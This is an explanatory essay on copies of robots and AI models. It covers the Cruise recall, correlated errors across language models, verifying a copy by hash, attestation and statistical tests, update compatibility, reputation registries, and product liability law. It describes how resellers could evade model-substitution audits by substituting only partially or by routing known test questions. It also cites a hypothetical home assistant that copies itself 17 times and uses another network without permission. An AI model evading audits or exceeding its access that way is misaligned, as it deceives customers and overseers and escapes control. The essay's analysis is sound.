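The defect would rarely have mattered. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business's *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Even at the higher rate, the fleet would have needed to drive about 7 million miles to have a 50% chance of one such collision. A single taxi driving 50,000 miles a year would have taken about 140 years to cover that distance.

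Cruise took about three weeks to find out whether the problem could recur, searching its driving data and simulating similar collisions. It didn't pause the driverless fleet until 26 October, so other cars with the same defect carried passengers for most of that time. By 7 November, when it filed the recall, Cruise had written an update that would have kept the car stationary and had installed it on its human-supervised test cars. It planned to update the driverless cars before they returned to service.

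#### What the company told regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The accident was only part of the reason, although Autonomous Vehicle International (2023) reported that it led the DMV to revoke the permits. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car moved again with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

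The defect was a reason to distrust every car that ran the software, but an update could fix it. No update could make up for the misleading account, which was a reason to distrust the company itself. The account also cast doubt on the rest of the fleet's record, because outsiders depend on a company to tell them how far its cars have driven and what happened in each crash. When hundreds of copies share a record, one false report can undermine trust in all of them, even if the software is good.

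It is hard to say how much each reason contributed to what followed. Cruise had a fix for the defect within about five weeks, but its driverless taxis never returned to public service. It also stopped supervised driving, which restarted on 14 May 2024, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi service that December. If the defect had been the only obstacle, the interruption would probably have been much shorter. But GM gave the cost of expanding the service and growing competition as its reasons for ending the funding, and people already had other doubts about the cars. On 16 October 2023, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation into how they behaved around pedestrians, after reports of two crashes and of cars intruding on people at crosswalks.

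Other recalls show that a fleet can keep its permits after a shared software fault. In spring 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 300 units, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* states that all of them had the defect. According to NHTSA, the software could wrongly predict the movement of buses and other vehicles that bend in the middle. Cruise updated it and kept operating. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 driverless cars because they could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had already updated its whole fleet by then, and its service continued.

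The comparison shows that regulators and passengers do not automatically reject a whole fleet when every car has the same fault. A company that finds the fault, fixes it and reports it accurately gives them a reason to keep trusting the other copies. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of honesty, because the crashes behind those two recalls were much less serious.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

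AI agents that run on the same language model share its learned parameters, but they do not always give the same answer, because most systems choose words partly at random and each agent may have different instructions and information. Their errors are still strongly related. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten agents based on one small model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.70.

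That makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of trials:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Forty agents were worth hardly more, because the total can never exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. Choosing words more randomly reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, and agents based on different models had an average correlation of 0.40.

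Begin and colleagues also compared the same models before and after training on examples of preferred answers, a common way to make models more helpful. This training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. These figures may not hold for other work, because the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, on which shared errors are especially likely.

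Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. Some of the difference is probably due to the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models.

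Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for models made by the same company, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a second opinion. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

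Forecasting shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It defines each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Three forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be scored against the same outcomes. Some of the correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were and is not evidence that the models share a flaw.

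These shared errors matter most when one AI system checks another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. They found that the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts any wrong answer it would also have given. If a company uses a copy of its programming agent to review the agent's code, the reviewer may catch random slips but will probably miss the mistakes the model makes consistently.

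A mixed group can still do well. In a small test in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), several language models listed the hazard codes for seven chemicals and then voted. The vote corrected 36 of 37 failures by individual models. But one model's failures all involved a single chemical, and another's involved three. Chance alone gave a 4-in-7 probability that these would not overlap, so the paper treats the result as weak evidence about whether the models fail independently.

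Agents can also fail together because they communicate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* cites earlier work on how similar agents can spread shared errors through a network and supervise each other poorly.

### When one fix reaches every copy

A fault that all copies share needs only one fix. NHTSA records that Cruise sent its update over the air to every car in its supervised test fleet. A taxi company whose human drivers share a dangerous habit has to retrain each of them, and some will forget what they were taught.

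This can make a fleet of copies safer than a fleet of machines with different faults. Suppose 1,000 robots share a fault that makes each one injure somebody once in 1,000 years on average. The fleet will cause its first injury after about a year. If the owner then leaves the robots running while taking three weeks to find and fix the fault, the expected number of further injuries is about 0.06. If each robot instead has a different but equally dangerous fault, fixing one after the first injury leaves the other 999, and the owner should still expect about one injury in the following year.

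The advantage depends on having time to act between the first failure and the next. Copies in different places usually fail at different times, because each fails only when it meets the conditions that trigger the fault. The two units on Ariane 5 failed 0.05 seconds apart. Somebody also has to notice the first failure, work out its cause and report it. A fault that causes slight damage to goods, or plausible but wrong advice, may affect thousands of people before anyone connects the cases.

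Updates are themselves a common cause of failure. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it a little over an hour later, but many of the crashed computers could not download a fix, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A fix can reach every copy at once only if they all still work well enough to receive it.

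A fix may also fail to solve the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and Austin's school district reported that the cars kept doing so after updates meant to prevent it. If a company trusts such an update too early, the whole fleet keeps operating with a fault that people believe is fixed.

Owners can reduce these risks by updating a few copies first and watching how they behave before updating the rest. This delays the fix for most copies, so the best pace depends on how dangerous the old fault is compared with any new one the update might introduce. If the old fault could kill someone soon, the owner can take all the copies out of service while a few test the update.

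When the copy hits somebody in its first month, the factory owner has to decide whether to stop the original too. The original has worked for six years without an accident, and without it the first crew would have to carry parts by hand for several days. But until somebody knows the cause, those six years are weak evidence that the original would have avoided the same collision, because it may never have faced a similar situation. The owner could stage the situation for the original with a dummy. If the original hits the dummy, both robots need the fix. If it stops in time, the inspector should check the copy's brakes and sensors, and whether the two machines are still running the same software.

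## How can anyone check that a copy is the same as the machine that earned the record?

Someone who can read a copy's files can check its software exactly by computing a hash, a short code derived from the files, and comparing it with the hash for the machine that earned the record. Customers of a remote AI service can usually compare only its answers, and tests that do this sometimes flag honest providers and miss dishonest ones. Machines that pass either check may still behave differently, because their bodies, instructions and memories can differ. An update to either machine also ends the match.

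### Checking a robot that the buyer can inspect

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines between wards. The seller says it matches a robot that has worked at another hospital for three years without an accident, and the buyer's engineers want to know whether that is true.

The seller's statement that the two robots are identical proves little. The seller may mean only that they are the same model, and even an honest seller may not know what the first hospital has changed on its robot since buying it. The statement does show who made the claim, which will matter if the claim is false and somebody gets hurt.

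Version numbers are slightly better evidence. If both robots display version 4.2, they probably run the same release of the maker's program. But a version number is a label that somebody chose, and it often doesn't cover learned parameters, maps or speed limits. Both robots could display 4.2 even if only one has spent three years learning its way around a hospital.

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, is far more precise. SHA-256, a widely used standard formula, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so two different files will practically never match by chance, and nobody knows a practical way to make them match on purpose. If the two hospitals hash their robots' files and get the same result, the files are the same.

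A match covers only the files the engineers hash, so they have to include the learned parameters and settings as well as the program. If the hashes differ, the engineers can't tell from them whether somebody corrected a spelling mistake or rewrote the steering code. A robot that learns every day has a different hash every day, so the engineers need the original's hash from the moment of copying. They should also read the files directly, because a robot that somebody has tampered with could report the hash they expect.

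Makers can also sign their software. The maker uses a secret key to produce a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that this is the file with the good record, because the maker signs every release, including the bad ones. It also does not show that the file is safe. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into network software from the company SolarWinds before SolarWinds signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the infected version.

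Hashes and signatures can be used to check files, but the robot may be running something else. Attestation addresses this by providing cryptographic evidence of which software a device is running. A secure chip in the robot hashes each piece of software as it loads and keeps the results where later software cannot erase them. The hospital then sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the hashes and that number together, using a key from the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the robot from replaying an old answer.

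Attestation is the strongest of these checks, but it depends on the chip, and someone who can open the robot may be able to extract the key. Many systems check software only when it loads, so they would miss an attacker who takes over a program that is already running. A dishonest seller could also have the robot forward the hospital's question to a genuine robot elsewhere and return that robot's answer, so the engineers should confirm that the key belongs to the unit they bought.

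Even if everything matches, the first robot may have earned most of its three-year record with earlier versions of its software. The engineers also need to test the new robot's brakes and cameras, which no hash covers.

### Checking an AI model on somebody else's computer

People who use a language model over the internet cannot hash its files, because they only send text to a provider and get text back. The provider may be the model's developer, a cloud company or a reseller, and it could save money by running a cheaper model than the one its customers pay for. Asking the model for its name does not help much, because it can be instructed to give a different one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) instructed several models to say that they were Meta's Llama, and the models generally did.

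A better method is to ask two services the same questions many times and compare the answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. In simplified form, the distance between services A and B is:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

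S(A, A) is the average similarity between two of A's answers to the same question, S(B, B) is the same average for B, and S(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. If both services run the same model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If answers from the same service agree at 12% of positions and answers from different services at 9%, D is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.06. To test whether chance could explain that value, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two services many times and counts how often D comes out at least as large.

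With 25 questions and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a hidden watermark or quantization (storing a model's parameters less precisely to save money), with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It always detected a switch from one model to another, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time. It also had more than a 50% chance of detecting a model that had received only 42 steps of extra training, even when that training was on computer code and the test used passages from Wikipedia. A copy that has learned a little on one task may therefore already differ on others.

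Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released, some as much as an entirely different model would. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies they tested, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that Together AI did not see the results before publication.

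#### How often the tests are wrong

A provider that wants to avoid detection can substitute the cheaper model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized model, the same test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag a service that used only the genuine model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

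In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited 24 services from three resellers that provide access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell them. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model by comparing its answers to a set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this check. Two services sold as GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

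To test how reliable such results were, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest services and three that secretly used another model, then ran LLMmap and the test by Gao and colleagues many times. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the same two tests with their own method while varying the services' instructions, randomness settings and access to documents.

| Test | Who measured it | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
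|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Zhang and colleagues | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| LLMmap | Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | Fang and colleagues | 29 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| LLMmap | Fang and colleagues | 19 of 30 | 14 of 60 |
| KBF | Fang and colleagues | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |

KBF uses questions about obscure numerical facts that a model answers consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. Two models seldom make the same consistent mistakes, and instructing a model to act as a customer-service agent does not change its mistakes much. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its own earlier ones on 1.3% of such questions, while answers from a reseller's service under that name differed from them on 43.8%.

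The figures for KBF come from its inventors, who tested it on few unaltered services. It wrongly flagged none of 16 in the main test and none of 28 in a later one, but by the rule of three, 44 trials without a false alarm exclude only false-alarm rates above about 7%. KBF also has trouble detecting partial substitution. It caught a cheating provider 95% of the time only when the provider used a substitute model for at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. Another method, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), requires the auditor to run the genuine model, which customers can't do if the company keeps its models secret.

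The test by Gao and colleagues raised the 29 false alarms because it assumes that both services have the same settings, which Fang and colleagues deliberately changed. The services did answer differently, although they used the same model. A customer who wants to know whether a reseller is cheating should prefer a test that ignores such differences. Gao and colleagues' test could still be useful to the hospital, which also wants to know about different instructions, since they could make a robot behave worse than the one with the good record.

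When cheating is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most accusations false. Suppose one provider in 100 substitutes another model, and an auditor uses LLMmap with the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured. Among 10,000 providers, the auditor would correctly flag 95 cheaters and wrongly flag 297 honest providers, so about three-quarters of the accusations would be false. If 45% of providers cheated, 96% of the accusations would be correct. A provider that passes may still be cheating, or may switch models the day after the audit.

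Attestation could settle whether a copy is the same model if providers agreed to offer it. Cai and colleagues ran a small model with and without the secure mode of an Nvidia processor. The secure mode reduced the amount of text the model produced per second by about 15% with a single request and about 3% with 64 requests at once, so the slowdown seems manageable for a busy service. Customers would still need a trustworthy source for the genuine model's hash, and they would have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the provider.

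### Why the same software can behave differently

A service can pass an identity test and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had fingerprints that matched the right model, although one match was unusually loose. Yet they answered only about 37% of questions based on the US medical licensing exam correctly on average, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

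Random word choice is a common source of differences between copies, but turning it off does not make their answers identical. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely next word fragment, then compared their own copies with those of commercial services. Over 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. Different processors and programs round numbers differently, which can change one fragment, and the rest of the answer can change with it.

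Instructions make a larger difference. An operator can tell one copy of a model to refuse medical questions and another to answer them briefly. Memory can have the same effect, since an assistant that has stored a patient's allergy may give different advice from a copy that has not. Tools matter too. A mistake that is harmless when made by a copy that can only read a hospital's pharmacy records could poison somebody when made by a copy that can also change them.

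Two robots can also differ in their sensors and wear, and their software diverges if either learns on the job. The hospital could store the software version it received and regularly run it and the current version on the same recorded situations to see how much the robot has changed.

### An update can make a better machine harder to work with

An update can increase a machine's accuracy and still leave its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, using recommendations from an AI adviser called Marvin. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed without error, but then they earned nothing.

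Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, which might be on every blue square, for instance. After 75 of the 150 objects, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some workers. The teams did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they did worse than teams whose adviser had stayed at 80%.

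A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails accepts its advice on 80 objects in 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin makes only 15 errors in 100. In the worst case, all 15 are on objects where the worker has learned to trust it. The worker still accepts 80 recommendations, but 15 of them are wrong, and the worker earns 20 cents.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital, reoffending and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data made every model more accurate overall, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. They could raise compatibility by penalizing new errors during training, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy.

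In the hospital, nurses may have learned that the robot always stops at a closed door, so they feel safe standing behind one. An update that lets the robot push doors open could improve its delivery times but also make it knock somebody over. If the maker updates every copy at once, staff in every hospital will have the wrong expectations.

#### How much of the record survives

Throwing away the whole record after every update would be wasteful, since most updates leave most behaviour alone. Keeping all of it would be reckless. A sensible compromise depends on how often the maker's earlier updates have caused trouble. Suppose the old version failed once in 1,000 tasks, and one update in 50 introduces a fault that raises the rate to one in 20. Before the updated robot has done anything, its expected failure rate is:

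0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002

The update has doubled the expected failure rate. But after 100 tasks without a failure, the chance that the robot has the fault falls from 2% to about 0.01%, and the expected rate is almost back to one in 1,000. The hospital could therefore watch the robot closely for its first 100 deliveries and then return to normal. A hundred deliveries would be too few for rarer harms. If the fault raised the chance of an injury from one in 100,000 deliveries to one in 10,000, the hospital would learn almost nothing from 100 safe deliveries.

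Engineers can also carry a record forward by testing compatibility, meaning whether a new version still completes the tasks the old version completed. Each of the new version's failures is either one the old version shared or a new error, so its failure rate is no higher than the old rate plus the rate of new errors. If engineers replay 10,000 tasks that the old version completed and the new version completes them all, the rule of three puts the rate of new errors below about 3 in 10,000. If the old record had ruled out failure rates above 1 in 10,000, the two results together would support a limit of roughly 4 in 10,000 for the new version, with a little less confidence. To keep most of a long record, engineers need a similarly long replay.

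Replaying recorded inputs works well for a program that labels images. It is harder for a robot, because a new version that turns left where the old one turned right would see things that no recording contains. The engineers then need a simulation, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

### Identity and reputation

A record is useful only if people can tell which machine it belongs to. An aircraft's tail number links it to its incidents and repairs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Each ID would identify one instance, such as a chat session, and link to information about it, including safety certificates and past incidents.

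The ID could link to incidents at several levels, including the instance, its user, one version of the system or all versions. If robots had similar IDs, an accident caused by a worn brake would go on that robot's record, while one caused by a software fault would go on the record of every robot with the same version. For chatbots, an instance's record will usually be almost empty, because a chat session may last only a few minutes. Chan and colleagues expect instance records to be more useful for future agents that act on their own for long periods.

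An ID can also be false. Chan and colleagues describe attackers who alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. A dishonest robot seller would do the last of these with the good robot's ID. Digital signatures can prevent forgery, but people still have to trust whoever wrote the ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that thieves could steal IDs and attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, mainly where AI systems can do a lot of damage, such as in financial transactions.

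*How do you trust a robot you've never met?* (Liphardt, 2025) argues that robots need verification and reputation systems like those people use for drivers and doctors. Liphardt would profit from such systems, because he is the chief executive of OpenMind, which develops robot software. He writes that the company's robots download their rules, including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, from the Ethereum blockchain when they start up. Anyone can then check that nobody has changed the rules. But a public copy of a rule against harming people is no evidence that the robot can follow it.

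A registry would also need protection against fake entries. A maker could register 100 robots that do not exist and report a perfect record for each. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. AlphaGalileo's *Do You Trust Me?* describes laboratory experiments by Stephanie Gil's group at Harvard in which robots analysed wireless signals to check whether messages from apparently different robots came from one transmitter. The robots then gave each sender a trust score and learned to ignore the likely impostors. A registry that receives its reports over the internet has no wireless signal to analyse, so somebody would have to inspect the robots or audit the maker.

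#### Shedding a bad record

A maker can escape a bad record by selling the same machine under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on the internet, where creating a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. In their model, players are paired at random and either cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

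If players always cooperated with newcomers, a cheat could get a payoff of 2, change names and do it again. Cooperation can survive if established players cheat newcomers once and cooperate with them afterwards. An established player who cheats then gains 1 by getting 2 instead of 1, but after changing names loses 2 at the next meeting with an established player by getting −1 instead of 1. Cheating brings no net gain on average as long as the player has at least an even chance of staying for another round. Friedman and Resnick call this treatment of newcomers "paying dues".

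Dues burden honest newcomers as well as cheats. Players could do without them by all agreeing to stop cooperating forever if anybody cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than requiring dues from newcomers. So it can be reasonable to distrust newcomers even if most of them are honest.

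For robots, dues could mean a few weeks of supervised work with empty trolleys. This would give the maker a reason not to discard a name and would also produce evidence about the robot. Friedman and Resnick model only the first effect, because they treat reputation as a motive to behave well, not as a sign of skill. A robot with fixed software will not drive more carefully to protect its name, but its maker might test the next version more thoroughly.

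A hash identifies software exactly, so matching hashes are good evidence that two programs are the same. But a maker can change one character in a comment and get a new hash with no bad record, which means that different hashes are no evidence that two programs behave differently. A registry should therefore link every hash to the company that released it, to keep the company's failures visible when it releases the same program under a new hash.

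Friedman and Resnick consider two other remedies. One is to charge for each new name, which discourages people from changing names but also excludes honest newcomers who can't afford the fee. The other is to have an issuer give each person a single permanent pseudonym per community, using cryptography to keep their real identity secret. A robot registry could similarly give each maker one permanent identity and record all its products under it.

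Owners can also sell a good name. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which skilled owners sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good reputation less informative but not worthless. A company that buys a trusted robot brand could put its own software into the machines and keep the name. Customers who compare hashes would at least notice that the software had changed.

A reliable way to check that a copy matches the original could also reduce the distrust that honest newcomers face. If the hospital can confirm by attestation that its new robot runs the software with the good record, it can shorten the trial and concentrate on what the software check leaves out, such as whether the robot stops in time on the hospital's own ramps.

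## Who is answerable when a copy fails?

The companies that make and run robots are usually answerable for the harm their copies do. If a fault in the shared software caused the injury, the software's maker normally has to pay, whichever copy was involved. If somebody at one site made a dangerous change, the site's operator may have to pay instead. Courts will struggle to tell these cases apart unless somebody has recorded what software the robot was running and what it did.

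Suppose one robot injures somebody and 999 others run the same program. Scrapping that robot leaves the fault in the others. Stopping every copy, as Cruise eventually did with its driverless taxis, prevents a repeat but also idles 999 machines that have hurt nobody. Neither measure punishes the robots, so the penalty falls on their owners, most of whom had nothing to do with the accident.

### Blaming a program that has many bodies

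A thought experiment on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities shows why it is hard to blame a copy. A robot called Crimbot 1 does something bad. Engineers move its program to a new body, which then confesses, and install a harmless program in the old one. It would be odd to punish the old body. But if guilt follows the program, every copy deserves punishment for something only one of them did. The blogger adds that any copy would have done the same in the same circumstances, so one might as well punish them all in advance. He concludes that such robots are not moral agents.

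One reader replies that people punish each other because they cannot rewire a faulty brain, whereas engineers can change a robot's software. Another thinks punishment could influence a robot only if it has desires that people can frustrate. Punishing its copies would work only if it cared what happened to them. The factory robot has no such concern, so the sensible response is to fix its program and look for a person to hold responsible.

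Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody answerable when a machine fails. He thought it fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after its sale changes in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can foresee. Matthias concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

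Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a related argument about an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not have predicted its choice and may have warned the army of the risk. The commander did not choose the target. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

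Copying partly weakens these arguments. The first accident may surprise everyone, but after it the maker knows what the other copies will do in the same conditions and can hardly call a second accident unforeseeable. But copying also makes the problem worse, because the factory owner's second robot contains six years of learning that the maker never saw and the new crew cannot inspect.

The usual reply is that lawmakers can make a company pay for harm its machine causes, even if nobody there could have predicted it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who thinks the "key question for law" is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots cause injuries. A company that profits from an unpredictable machine exposes other people to the risk, so it seems fair for the company to bear the cost. This compensates the victim,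 but it does not fully answer Sparrow's question of who is to blame for a killing, because a company can pay for a death that is nobody's fault.

Arbel and colleagues agree that each AI agent's actions must be traceable to a human, but they doubt that this will be enough. They imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies work with other companies' agents, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. They argue that if a court penalises the wrong agent, the guilty one has no reason to behave better.

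Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, mark each of its actions with a digital certificate, and pay damages for any harm it did. Its AI managers would therefore want to keep out agents that did not share their goals. The proposal assumes that agents have long-term goals and try not to lose resources, which is not true of the factory robot. The corporation could also run out of money, leaving its victims to depend on its human owners. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted.

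### Design defects and manufacturing defects

Product law distinguishes a flaw in a design from a flaw in a single unit. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which has influenced many state courts, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker was careful. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Inadequate instructions or warnings are a separate kind of defect. A cracked brake disc on one robot is a manufacturing defect, while software that drives a robot around blind corners at full speed is a design defect present in every copy.

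Some software faults don't fit neatly as either manufacturing defects or design defects. If a programmer mistypes a speed limit, the program departs from its intended design, as in a manufacturing defect, but every copy has the mistake, as in a design defect. The classification matters in American courts, where a victim often has to propose a safer design to prove a design defect, but not to prove a manufacturing defect.

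American courts generally treat software inside a machine as part of the machine. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after experts testified about faults in the software that controlled the throttle. Courts have been less consistent about software on its own. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app.

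American recalls usually cover a type or a batch of product. A carmaker that determines its vehicles have a safety defect, including one in the software, must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and then fix the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA's powers do not extend to warehouse robots, so if one failed, the owners of other copies would depend largely on the maker to warn them.

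### Heart devices that might have been faulty

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a device can be defective when nobody has shown that anything is wrong with it. The joined cases, C-503/13 and C-504/13, concerned Boston Scientific pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015) reports that in 2005 the German importer warned doctors that a seal in the pacemakers could gradually degrade and drain the battery early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. Health insurers later tried to recover the cost of the operations. No expert had examined the old pacemakers before they were discarded, so nobody could prove that those particular devices were faulty.

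The Court ruled that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, any one of them "may be classified as defective" without proof that it has the defect (quoted in In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*). The cost of surgery to replace a suspect pacemaker also counted as damage, as EU Law Radar notes. The company therefore had to pay for the surgery, even though the pacemaker might never have failed.

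It is unclear how far this ruling applies to robots. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the Court emphasised that patients with these devices are particularly vulnerable and that the devices have an "abnormal potential for damage". Unlike a patient with a suspect pacemaker, a factory crew can stop using a suspect robot and carry the parts by hand.

Exact copies are simpler than the pacemakers in one way. Only some of the pacemakers' seals would ever degrade, and nobody knew which. But if two robots' software has the same hash, any fault in one program is also in the other. Courts would need the Boston Scientific rule mainly for faults that differ between units, such as when some cameras in a batch come loose.

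### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

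Several of the rules matter for copies:

- Software is a product whether it runs on a robot or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software from outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial robot is still liable for its defects.
- A maker that can still send updates keeps control of the product. It cannot escape liability by showing that a fault arose after the sale if the cause was its own software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety.
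- A product's ability to learn counts when a court judges its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.
- If one unit of a production series has proved defective, a court may find another defective without examining it. This too is in the preamble, which guides how courts read the binding articles but does not have the same force. The preamble gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of a high-risk product. It does not explain whether robots with the same software but different production dates belong to one series.

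Failures of other copies can also help a victim prove that a defect caused the damage. Once a court has established that a product is defective, it must presume that the defect was the cause if that kind of damage is typical of it. The European Parliament and Council expect courts to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. A recall is relevant evidence, but does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective. A later update does not prove that the previous version was defective either, which should make companies less afraid to release a fix.

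Two exact copies could come under different laws. The original factory robot went on sale more than six years ago, so the 1985 rules apply to it, while a copy sold in 2027 would come under the new ones. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after the new rules start to apply may bring an older product under them. Learning can count as such a modification, which also restarts the ten-year period within which victims can normally claim.

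Under these rules, only people can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The factory owner therefore could not use the rules to recover the cost of stopping the original while engineers investigated the copy, and would bear that cost unless the purchase contract or another law shifted it to the maker.

#### Which countries have adopted them

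Each member state must put the directive into national law. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October 2026. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the directive against a private company and must sue under existing national law.

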